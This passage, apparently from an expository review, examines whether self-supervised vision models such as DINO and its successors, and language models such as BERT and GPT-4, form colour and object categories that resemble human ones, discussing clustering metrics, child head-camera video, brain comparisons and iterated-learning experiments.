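These figures come from a nearest-neighbour test. Researchers freeze the network, find the 20 labelled photographs whose representations are closest to that of a new photograph, and predict its class from their labels. In another common test, the linear readout, they use labels to train one extra layer on top of the frozen network. With one small architecture, DINO scored 74.5% by nearest neighbours and 77.0% by linear readout, while the same architecture trained with labels from the start scored 79.8%. The best DINO network reached 80.1% by linear readout. The nearest-neighbour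 score is more informative about categories because it shows that photographs from one class already lie close together before anyone trains a classifier.

People separate objects from their backgrounds without being taught, and DINO did this better than a network trained with labels. Caron and colleagues made a mask from the parts of each picture that a network weighted most heavily and compared it with the object's true outline. The overlap between mask and outline, as a percentage of the total area they covered, was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the label-trained network and 22.0% for a network with random weights.

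### DINO's successors

DINOv2, by Maxime Oquab and colleagues, added a task in which the student has to reconstruct the teacher's representation of individual image patches. It has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million selected images. *DINOv3*, by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images. On ImageNet, a linear readout reaches 87.3% accuracy with DINOv2 and 88.4% with DINOv3. The best models trained on captions score about 89%, so the lack of labels now lowers accuracy very little on this test.

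Longer training created a problem of its own. The network kept improving at naming whole pictures, but after about 200,000 training steps its description of individual patches got worse, and unrelated parts of a picture began to look alike to it. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a method called Gram anchoring. Let X_S be a table with one row of numbers for each patch, as the student describes it, and X_G the same table from an earlier version of the network. Training then also minimizes

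‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

Each product is a table of similarities between all pairs of patches. The patch descriptions can change freely as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. The repaired network, DINOv3, is good at finding objects without annotations. On one test collection, a simple algorithm using its patch descriptions found an object in 66% of the pictures, compared with 61% for the original DINO, 56% for DINOv2, and 21% and 14% for two models trained on captions.

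DINOv3's training signal comes purely from images, as Siméoni and colleagues write, but people had a large part in choosing those images. The researchers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to sort these into groups and sampled evenly across the groups. They also retrieved pictures similar to those in data sets they had selected, and added some public data sets, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet photographs.

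To see what the selection contributed, they trained networks on differently chosen images for a shorter time.

| Training images | ImageNet (linear readout) | ObjectNet (difficult pictures of objects) | iNaturalist 2021 (plant and animal species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Sampled evenly across groups | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Similar to chosen data sets | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
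| Full mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% |

Selecting the images raised the ImageNet score by only 2.4 points but the species score by 17. Species distinctions therefore seem to depend much more than ImageNet categories on which training images people choose. Web-DINO, a network of similar size that other researchers trained without selecting the images, scored within 3 points of DINOv3 on ImageNet but 16 points lower on species. Human choices also shaped the unselected pool, since it contains only pictures that people decided to post.

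*GramLoop* (August 2026) builds on DINOv3 by refining the frozen network's output without further training. It uses changes in the similarities between a picture's patches to decide when to refine.

### Counting hits

The nearest-neighbour test and the linear readout both use human labels to define the classes, so neither shows which groups a network would form on its own. To study those groups, researchers run a clustering algorithm on the network's representations and compare the resulting groups with human classes. The groups have no names, so each must be matched to a class such as "dog". The standard method, given in *A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020), is to pair groups with classes one-to-one so that as many pictures as possible are in the group paired with their own class, and to report the share of pictures that are. In practice, the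 Kuhn–Munkres algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. As described in *Self-Supervised Learning by Estimating Twin Class Distributions* (2021), the labels play no part in training and serve only to name the groups.

Suppose a model sorts 100 dogs, 100 wolves and 100 cats into three groups.

| | Dogs | Wolves | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Group B | 40 | 45 | 0 |
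| Group C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The best pairing makes A the dogs, B the wolves and C the cats. It gives 60 + 45 + 100 = 205 hits out of 300, or 68%. Chance is about 33%, or slightly more because the rule always picks the highest-scoring pairing. Despite the high score, the model hasn't separated dogs from wolves. Group A contains 60% of the dogs and 55% of the wolves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that recognised cats and guessed randomly between dog and wolf for every other animal would score about 67%.

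The NID doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.42 between the three groups and the three classes, the same as for a model that puts all the dogs and wolves into a single group. A single score can't show which distinctions a model has made, so we need the whole table or a separate score for each pair of classes.

### Who sets the number of groups

Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, reported the first fully unsupervised result above 70% on ImageNet. They kept DINOv2 frozen and trained 50 small classifiers on top of it, each of which learned to put a picture in the same group as its close neighbours. They combined the 50 groupings into one and used it to train a final classifier. This classifier scored 70.4% on ImageNet, where chance is about 0.1%, and 99.3% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

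The method doesn't use the labels, but it does use the number of classes, which Baydar and Akbas describe as common practice. It also includes a step that encourages the classifiers to use all their groups about equally often. This step suits ImageNet, which has roughly equal numbers of photographs in each class, but a learner looking at the world couldn't count on that balance.

In the example of dogs, wolves and cats, a clustering algorithm set to find two groups would probably separate the cats from the dogs and wolves, which is a sensible result. If it is set to find three, it has to draw another border even if the representation has no good place for one, so the bad border between dogs and wolves comes from requiring three groups.

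One standard way to estimate the number of groups is to cluster the pictures several times with different numbers and keep the one that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. Another method starts a group wherever pictures lie densely together, but somebody has to set how densely. These methods can work well when there is one obvious level of grouping. Photographs of animals have several, since dogs form a group among the animals and terriers form one among the dogs. Siméoni and colleagues grouped their Instagram pictures at five levels, with 25,000 groups at the coarsest and 200 million at the finest.

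### Video from children's heads

Video from a camera on a child's head reflects far fewer of the choices that photographers make, such as those in the cups and bowls example. The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of such video from three children, recorded for an hour or two a week from about 6 to 31 months of age. In an early experiment, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) found that a linear readout from networks trained on this video without labels could accurately classify things in the child's surroundings.

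In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) compared many sources of training data. They trained the same vision transformer with DINO on each source, tested it on nine tasks, and reported the results as percentages of the scores from a network trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
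| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| Video from all three children | 70.2 |
| Video from one child (194 hours) | 69.7 |
| A random 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The results for the three children were similar, ranging from 64.5 to 69.7. The combined video amounts to about 40 days of a child's waking life, so the networks had much less visual experience than a two-year-old.

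Orhan and Lake also found broad categories. They averaged the network's representations of the test photographs in each ImageNet class and plotted the 1,000 averages. Dogs, birds, reptiles, insects, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing tended to fall into separate regions. This structure was weak or absent in a network with random weights.

The averaging in the plot uses ImageNet's labels, so the plot shows that human classes such as "beagle" and "poodle" end up near each other, but not that the network would have formed either class without the labels. Orhan and Lake's nearest-neighbour examples avoid this problem and also suggest that related categories lie close together. Among the photographs closest to one of an elephant, those that didn't show elephants were often of dogs, primates or other mammals. Closeness also depended on surface appearance. For example, the photographs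 closest to one of a thatched roof included rolls of hay.

Networks therefore still find the broad categories when photographers' choices are largely absent. This is good evidence for the world-structure view of broad categories, at least for animals, but weaker evidence for things people design, such as vehicles and musical instruments. A child also chooses where to look, and Orhan and Lake note that these choices structure the video before it reaches any network.

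Bria Long and colleagues have designed BabyView, a head-mounted camera for recording children's early social and visual surroundings. SAYCam frames are often blurred, so researchers could use BabyView's sharper video to check whether finer categories appear.

### Whether ImageNet's centred objects do the work

The crop-matching task implicitly assumes that everything in an image belongs together. This is nearly true of a typical ImageNet photograph, which has one object in the middle, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. In an image of a cluttered kitchen, one crop may show a kettle and another a cat. Training would then make the network represent the kettle and the cat similarly, and it would learn more about kitchens than about cats.

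Orhan and Lake's networks show some sign of this. Compared with the network trained on all of ImageNet, they responded more to the background and less to the object, and they were worse at recognising objects against backgrounds not used to train the readout. But networks trained on small samples of ImageNet also responded more to the background, even though their photographs had objects in the middle like the rest of ImageNet, so the variety of pictures may matter more than the framing. Orhan and Lake therefore suggest that a network needs to see objects against many different backgrounds.

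In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) compared networks with human brain responses. Training on more varied images, including faces and scenes, could make a network more brain-like by giving it richer features, or less brain-like if learning about objects depends on ImageNet's close, centred views. The match with brain responses held up across the image sets they tried, so it doesn't seem to require ImageNet's framing.

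That result concerns brain responses, not the groups a network forms. A more direct test would paste several objects into each ImageNet photograph, away from the centre, and check which groups remain. If dogs still formed a group, the framing could not explain it.

### Brain responses without labels

Konkle and Alvarez used a contrastive method, which pulls together the representations of crops from the same photograph, as DINO does, but also pushes those of different photographs apart. For each photograph, training moved the representations of five altered crops toward their average and away from the representations of the 4,096 most recent images. The network therefore learned to treat every photograph as unique, which is nearly the opposite of learning categories.

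A network trained without labels still learned to group objects by category. Using nearest neighbours, it identified the ImageNet class of 37.3% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for an untrained network and 58.8% for one with the same architecture trained with labels. Konkle and Alvarez argue that objects of one kind end up close together because they share visible features. The network must represent each photograph in a small number of dimensions, and similar photographs get similar representations.

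Training with labels added 21 points of accuracy but didn't make the network more like the brain. Both networks were compared with brain scans of people looking at objects, across three stages of visual processing. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the self-supervised network matched the scans about as well as the label-trained one or better. The label-trained network never did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

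This result is more impressive for some pictures than for others. For eight items shown at five angles, both networks explained over 80% of the variation that any model could explain. For 72 everyday objects, in the most advanced of the three stages, the self-supervised network explained 32% and the label-trained one 28%. The two are about equal there mainly because both miss most of the finer distinctions that the brain makes. Höfling and colleagues' warning applies here too, since a test that can't separate good models will tend to find them equal.

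Other studies have found the same parity. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that contrastive networks predicted the responses of neurons in macaque visual areas as well as the best label-trained networks did. Networks trained on children's head-camera video also gave brain-like results. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compared contrastive and label-trained versions of one architecture on human brain scans and found that the contrastive version did equally well or slightly better in several visual areas. Training with and without labels can therefore make networks similarly brain-like, although the training objective affected agreement with human judgements in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison. The units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective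 regions* also came from a network trained without labels, although these categories are very broad.

### Looks and meanings

A network can match brain responses and still group objects for different reasons than people do. To find these reasons, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, took 4.7 million human choices from the THINGS odd-one-out task and had a network do the same task on 20 million image triplets. For both people and the network, they looked for a small set of dimensions that could reproduce the choices, scoring every object zero or higher on each dimension. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

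Two raters looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or the network. They judged whether the dimension was mainly about meaning, as in "food-related", or looks, as in "round" or "green". People's dimensions were mostly about meaning. The network had many more dimensions that were about looks or a mixture of the two, and these also had more influence on its choices.

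Human and network dimensions that seemed to match often differed in detail. Animals and little else scored highly on people's animal dimension. On the network's nearest dimension, cages and mesh also scored highly and some animals scored low, apparently because the network had learned what animal pictures tend to contain. Overall, the human and network similarities between objects correlated at 0.55.

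VGG-16, the main network in this study, was trained with ImageNet's labels, so its emphasis on appearance can't come from a lack of labels. Mahner and colleagues found the same emphasis in a self-supervised network and a weaker one in CLIP, which learned from captions. That fits the idea that language supplies some of the meaning, though CLIP was also trained on far more images, which could explain the difference. The comparison with people may be slightly unfair to the networks, because a person who sees a photograph of a corkscrew knows what it is for, while a network trained only on photographs has only visual information.

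The best-known mismatch between people and networks concerns texture and shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed ImageNet classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly answered "elephant". One might expect crop-matching to encourage this reliance on texture, because a small crop often shows only a patch of fur, which the student has to match to the whole animal.

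A network that relies on texture can still represent shape. The one that Mahner and colleagues studied had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things, even if its classifications didn't reveal them. Newer self-supervised models also recognise objects much better when texture is missing. With a linear readout trained on ordinary photographs, DINOv2 recognises 65.4% of the sketches in a collection covering ImageNet's classes, and DINOv3 recognises 71.3%, about the same as the best models trained on captions. Part of the gain may come from drawings among the web images used for training. It is also uncertain how far human vision depends on texture. Mahner and colleagues cite evidence of texture-like representations of objects in human visual cortex, and they consider it an open question whether the early stages of human object recognition have a similar bias toward visual appearance.

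### Which levels appear

Broad categories such as animals, vehicles and food appear most reliably. They appear even when a network is trained on a single child's video, and when networks miss the finer classes, their errors still reflect the broad ones. *SCAN* (2020), an early method for grouping ImageNet's photographs without labels, mostly confused classes within the same broader group, such as two breeds of dog.

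Models also find everyday kinds such as dog, cat, car and ship when the network is strong and the photographs are good. The evidence is the 99.3% result on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are everyday kinds. The evidence from children's video is weaker for these kinds, because Orhan and Lake's tests of them used labels in the readout.

Vision models trained without labels only partly recover breeds, species and other fine categories. Dog breeds make up about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they can account for at most about 12 points of the 30% that Baydar and Akbas's method gets wrong. More than 17 points of error must come from other classes. Some of the error is probably due to ImageNet's choice of classes. *SCAN* notes that even a person would find it hard to sort the photographs into these classes without knowing them in advance.

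Vision models often represent fine distinctions even when they don't group images by them. A linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv3's frozen features gets 89.8% on iNaturalist's plant and animal species, so the features must already capture most of the relevant differences. The labels determine which of those differences count as borders. As with colour, systems can share a representation without drawing the same borders, but for objects this mismatch appears at the fine levels and mostly disappears at the broad ones.

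Categories that don't match appearance are the hardest for a self-supervised model to find. A husky looks more like a wolf than like a pug, but people call the husky and the pug dogs because of their ancestry and their life with humans. A network might still group the two dogs together by using the backgrounds, since huskies appear on sofas more often than wolves do. Researchers could test this by photographing huskies, pugs and wolves against the same plain background and having the network sort the photographs into two groups. If it grouped the huskies with the wolves in these photographs but with the pugs in ordinary ones, its dog category would depend on the backgrounds.

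## Colour and object categories in language models

Unlike self-supervised vision models, language models learn from text that contains category names. This text often uses *red* and *green*, and probably includes paint catalogues, web design manuals and articles about the World Color Survey. If a language model divides colours as English speakers do, the simplest explanation is that it copied the division from its training text. Alternatively, the model may have its own bias towards human-like categories, which would appear even with words it has never seen.

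A model that copies people may have stored which words they use for which colours. It may also have learned something more general from text, such as which colours belong together, and applied it to new words. It would then have a bias, but one learned from people. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem about chains of learners doesn't distinguish such a bias from a built-in one, because a learner's prior includes everything it has already learned.

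### What text reveals about colour

A language model trained only on text can learn something about which colour words name similar colours. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the 18 colour words that 51 American English speakers used most often for the 330 World Color Survey chips. For every pair of words, they compared the similarity of the model's representations with the similarity of the words' average colours in CIELAB.

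They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model and CIELAB rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When the words were placed in sentences, BERT and ELECTRA reached about 0.25 in their best layers. At that level, the model and CIELAB agree on which of two word pairs is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.23, and plain counts of neighbouring words reached 0.11 to 0.17. Much of the signal therefore comes from simple co-occurrence, as it did when Huh and colleagues counted neighbouring pixels.

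Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear function to predict each chip's CIELAB coordinates from the model's representations, which seemed to work much better. The function explained about three quarters of the variation in the coordinates, after subtracting what it explained when they shuffled the chips' colours. But the input for each chip was the average of the representations of the words people had used for it. Eighteen lists of random numbers, one for each word, would probably also do well on this test, because the averages already reflect how people named each chip. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this out. The co-occurrence counts scored nearly as well as the language models, 0.70 to 0.72 against 0.74 to 0.78, which fits that suspicion.

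Representations of warm colour words also matched CIELAB more closely than those of cool ones. The match was worse for words that tend to occur in fixed combinations, which makes sense because a phrase like *red tape* gives no information about what red looks like.

### What a single description leaves out

Text also has limits as a source of meaning, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, derived one of them mathematically. In their model, a speaker intends a meaning M, shares a context C with the listener, and produces an utterance U. Someone who has only the utterance is left with the uncertainty

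H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, which is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The second is the part that only the context can resolve. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose there are eight shades, and "the blue one" leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which of them the speaker meant. Then no listener can be right more than about 63% of the time, however much text it has read. The ceiling can be generous: if the 2 bits come from four equally likely shades, the best possible guess is right only 25% of the time.

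Cheng and Cotterell tested whether language models' internal representations capture continuous meanings, using 38,975 rounds of a colour game. In each round, one person described one of three visible colours in free text, such as "darkish red", and a partner picked the right one. The researchers passed the descriptions to six models and trained small networks to recover the intended colour from the models' representations, without showing them the other two colours. They scaled each CIELAB axis to run from 0 to 1 and counted a guess as correct if it lay within 0.2 of the target. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models stayed below it, including three that had also been trained on images.

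The 70% figure is less certain than the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell estimated the remaining uncertainty by training a classifier on the same kind of representations, and a weak classifier would make the ceiling look lower than it is. The largest model also had only 14 billion parameters, and they expect that state-of-the-art models might get closer to the ceiling.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It limits how well a listener can tell which shade a speaker had in mind on one occasion, and it applies equally to a person who hears "darkish red" over the telephone. It does not limit how well a reader can learn the boundary between red and orange from many texts, some of which pair colour words with exact colours.

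### Naming colours from codes

Web pages specify colours with hex codes, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue light. Pure red, for example, is #FF0000. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) used these codes in prompts to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Marjieh and colleagues first asked the models to rate how similar two colours were, giving them three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings of 14 colours correlated with people's at 0.89. The human ratings came from a classic study, so they may have been in the training text. But memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did well on musical pitch, for which the researchers used new human data. Its pitch ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, about as closely as the ratings of two halves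 of the human group correlated with each other (0.90).

In the naming test, the models and 154 people assigned the 330 WCS chips to 15 colour names, in English or in Russian. The table gives the models' agreement with people on the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
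| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| English speakers in an earlier laboratory study | 0.73 to 0.75 | – |

GPT-4's colour naming was the closest to people's, but it still differed from theirs more than two groups of English speakers differed from each other. Its most visible error was overusing *turquoise*, which it gave as the main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

The Russian results are more useful for deciding between copying and a general bias. Russian speakers use *sinij* for darker blues and *goluboj* for lighter ones, and GPT-4 made the same distinction when questioned in Russian, although it put the border in a different place (18 chips for *sinij* and 33 for *goluboj*, where people had 29 and 26). The colour codes were identical in both languages, so neither the colours nor a single fixed bias can explain why the categories changed with the language. The model must have learned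 from Russian text how Russian speakers talk about blue.

GPT-4 had also learned from images, but this probably contributed little. Its advantage over the other two models was about as large for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour.

### Thirty-nine models and fourteen words

Imel and Zaslavsky gave a similar test to 39 models from six families, including GPT-2 (2019) and Google's Gemini 2.0. They described each colour chip by its sRGB values, three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue, and asked the model to pick one of 14 English colour words.

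Many models did badly. Some, including many "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, produced scattered answers with no recognisable categories. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones, which had further training in following requests, tended to do better. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came closest to English, though neither matched it exactly. However, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, still matched English poorly.

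Imel and Zaslavsky find it striking that models trained on so much English fail at this, but the test requires more than knowledge of English colour categories. A model must work out that the numbers are colour coordinates, convert them into something like a colour, and follow the instruction to choose from the list. Performance could improve when the researchers wrote "rgb=" in front of the numbers, so part of the difficulty lay in interpreting them. The training history of one model, Olmo 2 32B, also suggests that the test requires more than knowledge of English. Its agreement with English rose only slightly while it trained on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then jumped within 1,000 steps of a later stage that used selected text, including examples of instructions.

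Among the failures, the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B produced a system that resembled Mayoruna, one of the WCS languages, more than English. So did one version of Qwen 2.5 when given the colours as images. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like categories without having the English ones. This is plausible, but a compact division of colour space often resembles one of the 110 languages by chance, as the random Gaussian vocabularies showed.

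Showing the colours as images instead of numbers helped the smaller models but not the larger ones, which it sometimes made worse. Switching from sRGB to CIELAB coordinates had a much larger effect. Even the four best models then produced noisy systems that fitted English poorly, as Marjieh and colleagues had already found with earlier models.

### Invented words in a chain of prompts

To test whether the good models were only repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning with made-up words. They copied Xu and colleagues' experiment with human learners and reused its random starting systems.

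1. The prompt lists some chips with their labels, such as *Tovo* and *Feglu*. It calls the three numbers for each chip "features" and never mentions colour. There are six examples for each word in the vocabulary.
2. The model labels all 330 chips one at a time. Each time, the prompt also includes the full list of examples and the model's ten most recent answers.
3. The researchers draw a random sample of these answers, which becomes the list of examples for the next generation.
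4. The chain ends after 13 generations, or sooner if two generations in a row use a single word for everything.

The model's weights never change, so it learns the invented words only from the prompt. Imel and Zaslavsky ran chains with two to six words, as Xu and colleagues had, and added a condition with 14. They used only four large instruction-tuned models: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

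In all four models, the category systems moved towards the IB limit, mostly within about four generations, and became more like the WCS languages. The researchers measured this similarity as an average over all the surveyed languages, so a system can score well by being typical without being very close to any single language. Gemini's final systems covered about the same range of complexity as human languages, while the other three models' systems ended up at the low end.

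Imel and Zaslavsky relied less on human data than Carlsson and colleagues did in their chains. Both studies used Zaslavsky and colleagues' estimate of how often people need each colour, but Imel and Zaslavsky used it only for scoring and sampled their training examples evenly.

The researchers did influence the range of complexity, though, because they started the chains with different numbers of words. A system with k words can have at most log₂ k bits of complexity, which is 1 bit for two words, 2.6 for six and 3.8 for fourteen. If a model keeps all its words in use, the different starting numbers alone will spread its systems across the human range. Gemini mostly kept its words, while the other models tended to lose them.

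The models may lose words more from poor memory than from a preference for simplicity. In the 14-word condition the prompt contains 84 examples, and the models often gave the wrong label for a chip that was on the list. Only Gemini got 80% of them right, and only occasionally. Four smaller models did much worse, with 19 of their 20 chains ending with one word for everything and the other with two words. Chains also collapsed more often when they were run without the last ten answers.

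### Where the bias comes from

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are "not merely mimicking patterns in their training data" and have a human-like bias towards efficiency. There is good evidence that the models aren't just copying how people use particular colour words, because nobody uses *Feglu* as a colour word. It is much harder to determine whether human colour categories contributed to the bias.

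They checked in two ways whether the systems were more than compact patches. When they rotated the final systems along the hue dimension, Gemini's became significantly less efficient and less like human languages, so its borders were well placed. The results for the other models were less conclusive. In the 14-word condition, they replaced the language model with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each chip the label of the example with the closest sRGB values. The three other models matched human languages less well than this rule did, but Gemini did better than the rule on every measure.

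Gemini beat the nearest-neighbour rule, so it did something better than copying the closest example. This doesn't show that it used knowledge of colour, because the rule is crude and lets a single stray example determine the word for all the chips around it. A rule that averaged the examples of each word, or that measured distances in CIELAB, would be a harder test.

Gemini's chains were also more efficient than those of Xu and colleagues' volunteers and closer to the WCS languages. Sharing people's learning bias would not by itself explain why Gemini came closer to human languages than human learners did. It might well have done so if it recognised the numbers as colours and had learned from text and images where languages usually divide them. Better recall of the examples could also explain the result. The volunteers knew colour words too, so the human experiment has a similar problem with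 prior knowledge.

The researchers' one trial outside colour makes recognition more plausible. They used 64 "Shepard circles", which vary in radius and in the angle of a line inside the circle, with eight values of each. Gemini started from random labels with four words, and over the generations its categories became compact and depended on both radius and angle. This happened only when it saw pictures of the circles. When the researchers described each circle by two numbers, as they had described colours by three, Gemini struggled. They think this is because colour codes are common online, whereas probably no text would let a model connect the pairs of numbers with what the circles look like.

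If that is right, the success with colour depended on what the model had already learned about colour codes. A general tendency to group similar inputs should also have worked for the pairs of numbers, since circles with similar radii and angles have similar numbers. The pictures do suggest a more general preference for compact categories, but the researchers tested only one model and did not measure how efficient the circle systems were.

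The failure with CIELAB coordinates raises the same question. Because of it, Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains only with sRGB, to test the models under ideal conditions. But naming a chip in English from its CIELAB coordinates requires knowing what the coordinates mean, while learning *Tovo* and *Feglu* from examples doesn't. A learner that knew nothing about colour and only grouped nearby numbers should find CIELAB easier, because efficiency in the IB model depends on CIELAB distances. Chains in CIELAB would therefore test for a general bias better than chains in sRGB.

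An even simpler test would be to swap the red and green values of every chip, which leaves the distances between chips unchanged. A learner that uses only the distances would divide the chips as before. One that recognises the triples as colours would place its borders to suit the swapped colours, so its systems would fit the real chips less well.

Imel and Zaslavsky say the origin of the bias is unclear, and list training data, instruction tuning and model size as possible causes. The models they tested came out in early 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would probably keep more words in use, so it matters little that only one of the four covered the human range. Stronger models would also be more likely to recognise a colour code without a hint, which makes the swapped-channel test more necessary.

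### Object categories in word representations

For objects, text contains the categories more directly, since people write that a chair is a piece of furniture. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. People in those studies judged how well 1,049 items, such as *chair*, *robin* and *orange*, fitted 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit.

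Shani and colleagues took each model's representations of the item names, sorted them into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the agreement with adjusted mutual information. Like the adjusted Rand index, it is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average was about 0.45 for the representations at the input, before the model takes any context into account, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. (Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores flatters the models somewhat.)

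BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec, a 2013 model that learns only from which words occur near each other, did about as well as the large models. The broad categories of objects are thus easy to recover from plain word statistics, and this result can be explained without a bias towards efficient categories. The categories also appear early, with most of the agreement present after the first fifth of training in OLMo-7B. Olmo 2 learned to name colours from numbers much later, presumably because that task requires connecting words to numbers as well as knowing the words.

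The models were much worse at ranking the members of a category by typicality. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, assuming that *robin* should be closer to *bird* than *penguin* is. At the input layer, the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text one word at a time, as chatbots do.

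This is a weak test of what a large model has learned, though. The distance between two words reflects everything about how people use them, and writers are more likely to mention that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, because readers already know that a robin is one. Asking the models to rate typicality, as Marjieh and colleagues asked them to rate similarity, might give a different answer. It would also allow tests of closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal representations outside researchers can't see.

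### Are human object categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues' most provocative claim is that language models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

where a lower score is better and β is 1. The first term is complexity, as in the IB model. The second, called distortion, is low if each group contains only similar items. At every number of clusters they tried, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

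The comparison nearly guarantees this result. Distortion depends on distances in the model's own representation, and the k-means algorithm forms groups that make those distances small, while human categories were not formed that way. If a model represents *bat* near *sparrow* but people class bats with dogs and horses, the human category has a higher distortion because it doesn't match the model's representation, whether or not it is efficient for people. The problem resembles that of the two species with different senses, where each species' efficient vocabulary looks inefficient when judged by the other's senses.

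The choice of distance measure also explains why Shani and colleagues seem to contradict Imel and Zaslavsky, who describe human categories as close to optimal. Imel and Zaslavsky measure accuracy in CIELAB, a colour space that approximates human perception, and they cite earlier work that found near-optimal compression in human words for household objects too. Shani and colleagues' human categories might do much better if the distances came from human similarity judgements, such as the millions of odd-one-out choices people have made for the THINGS pictures. Clustering the items by those distances would then show how far the models' groupings fall short.
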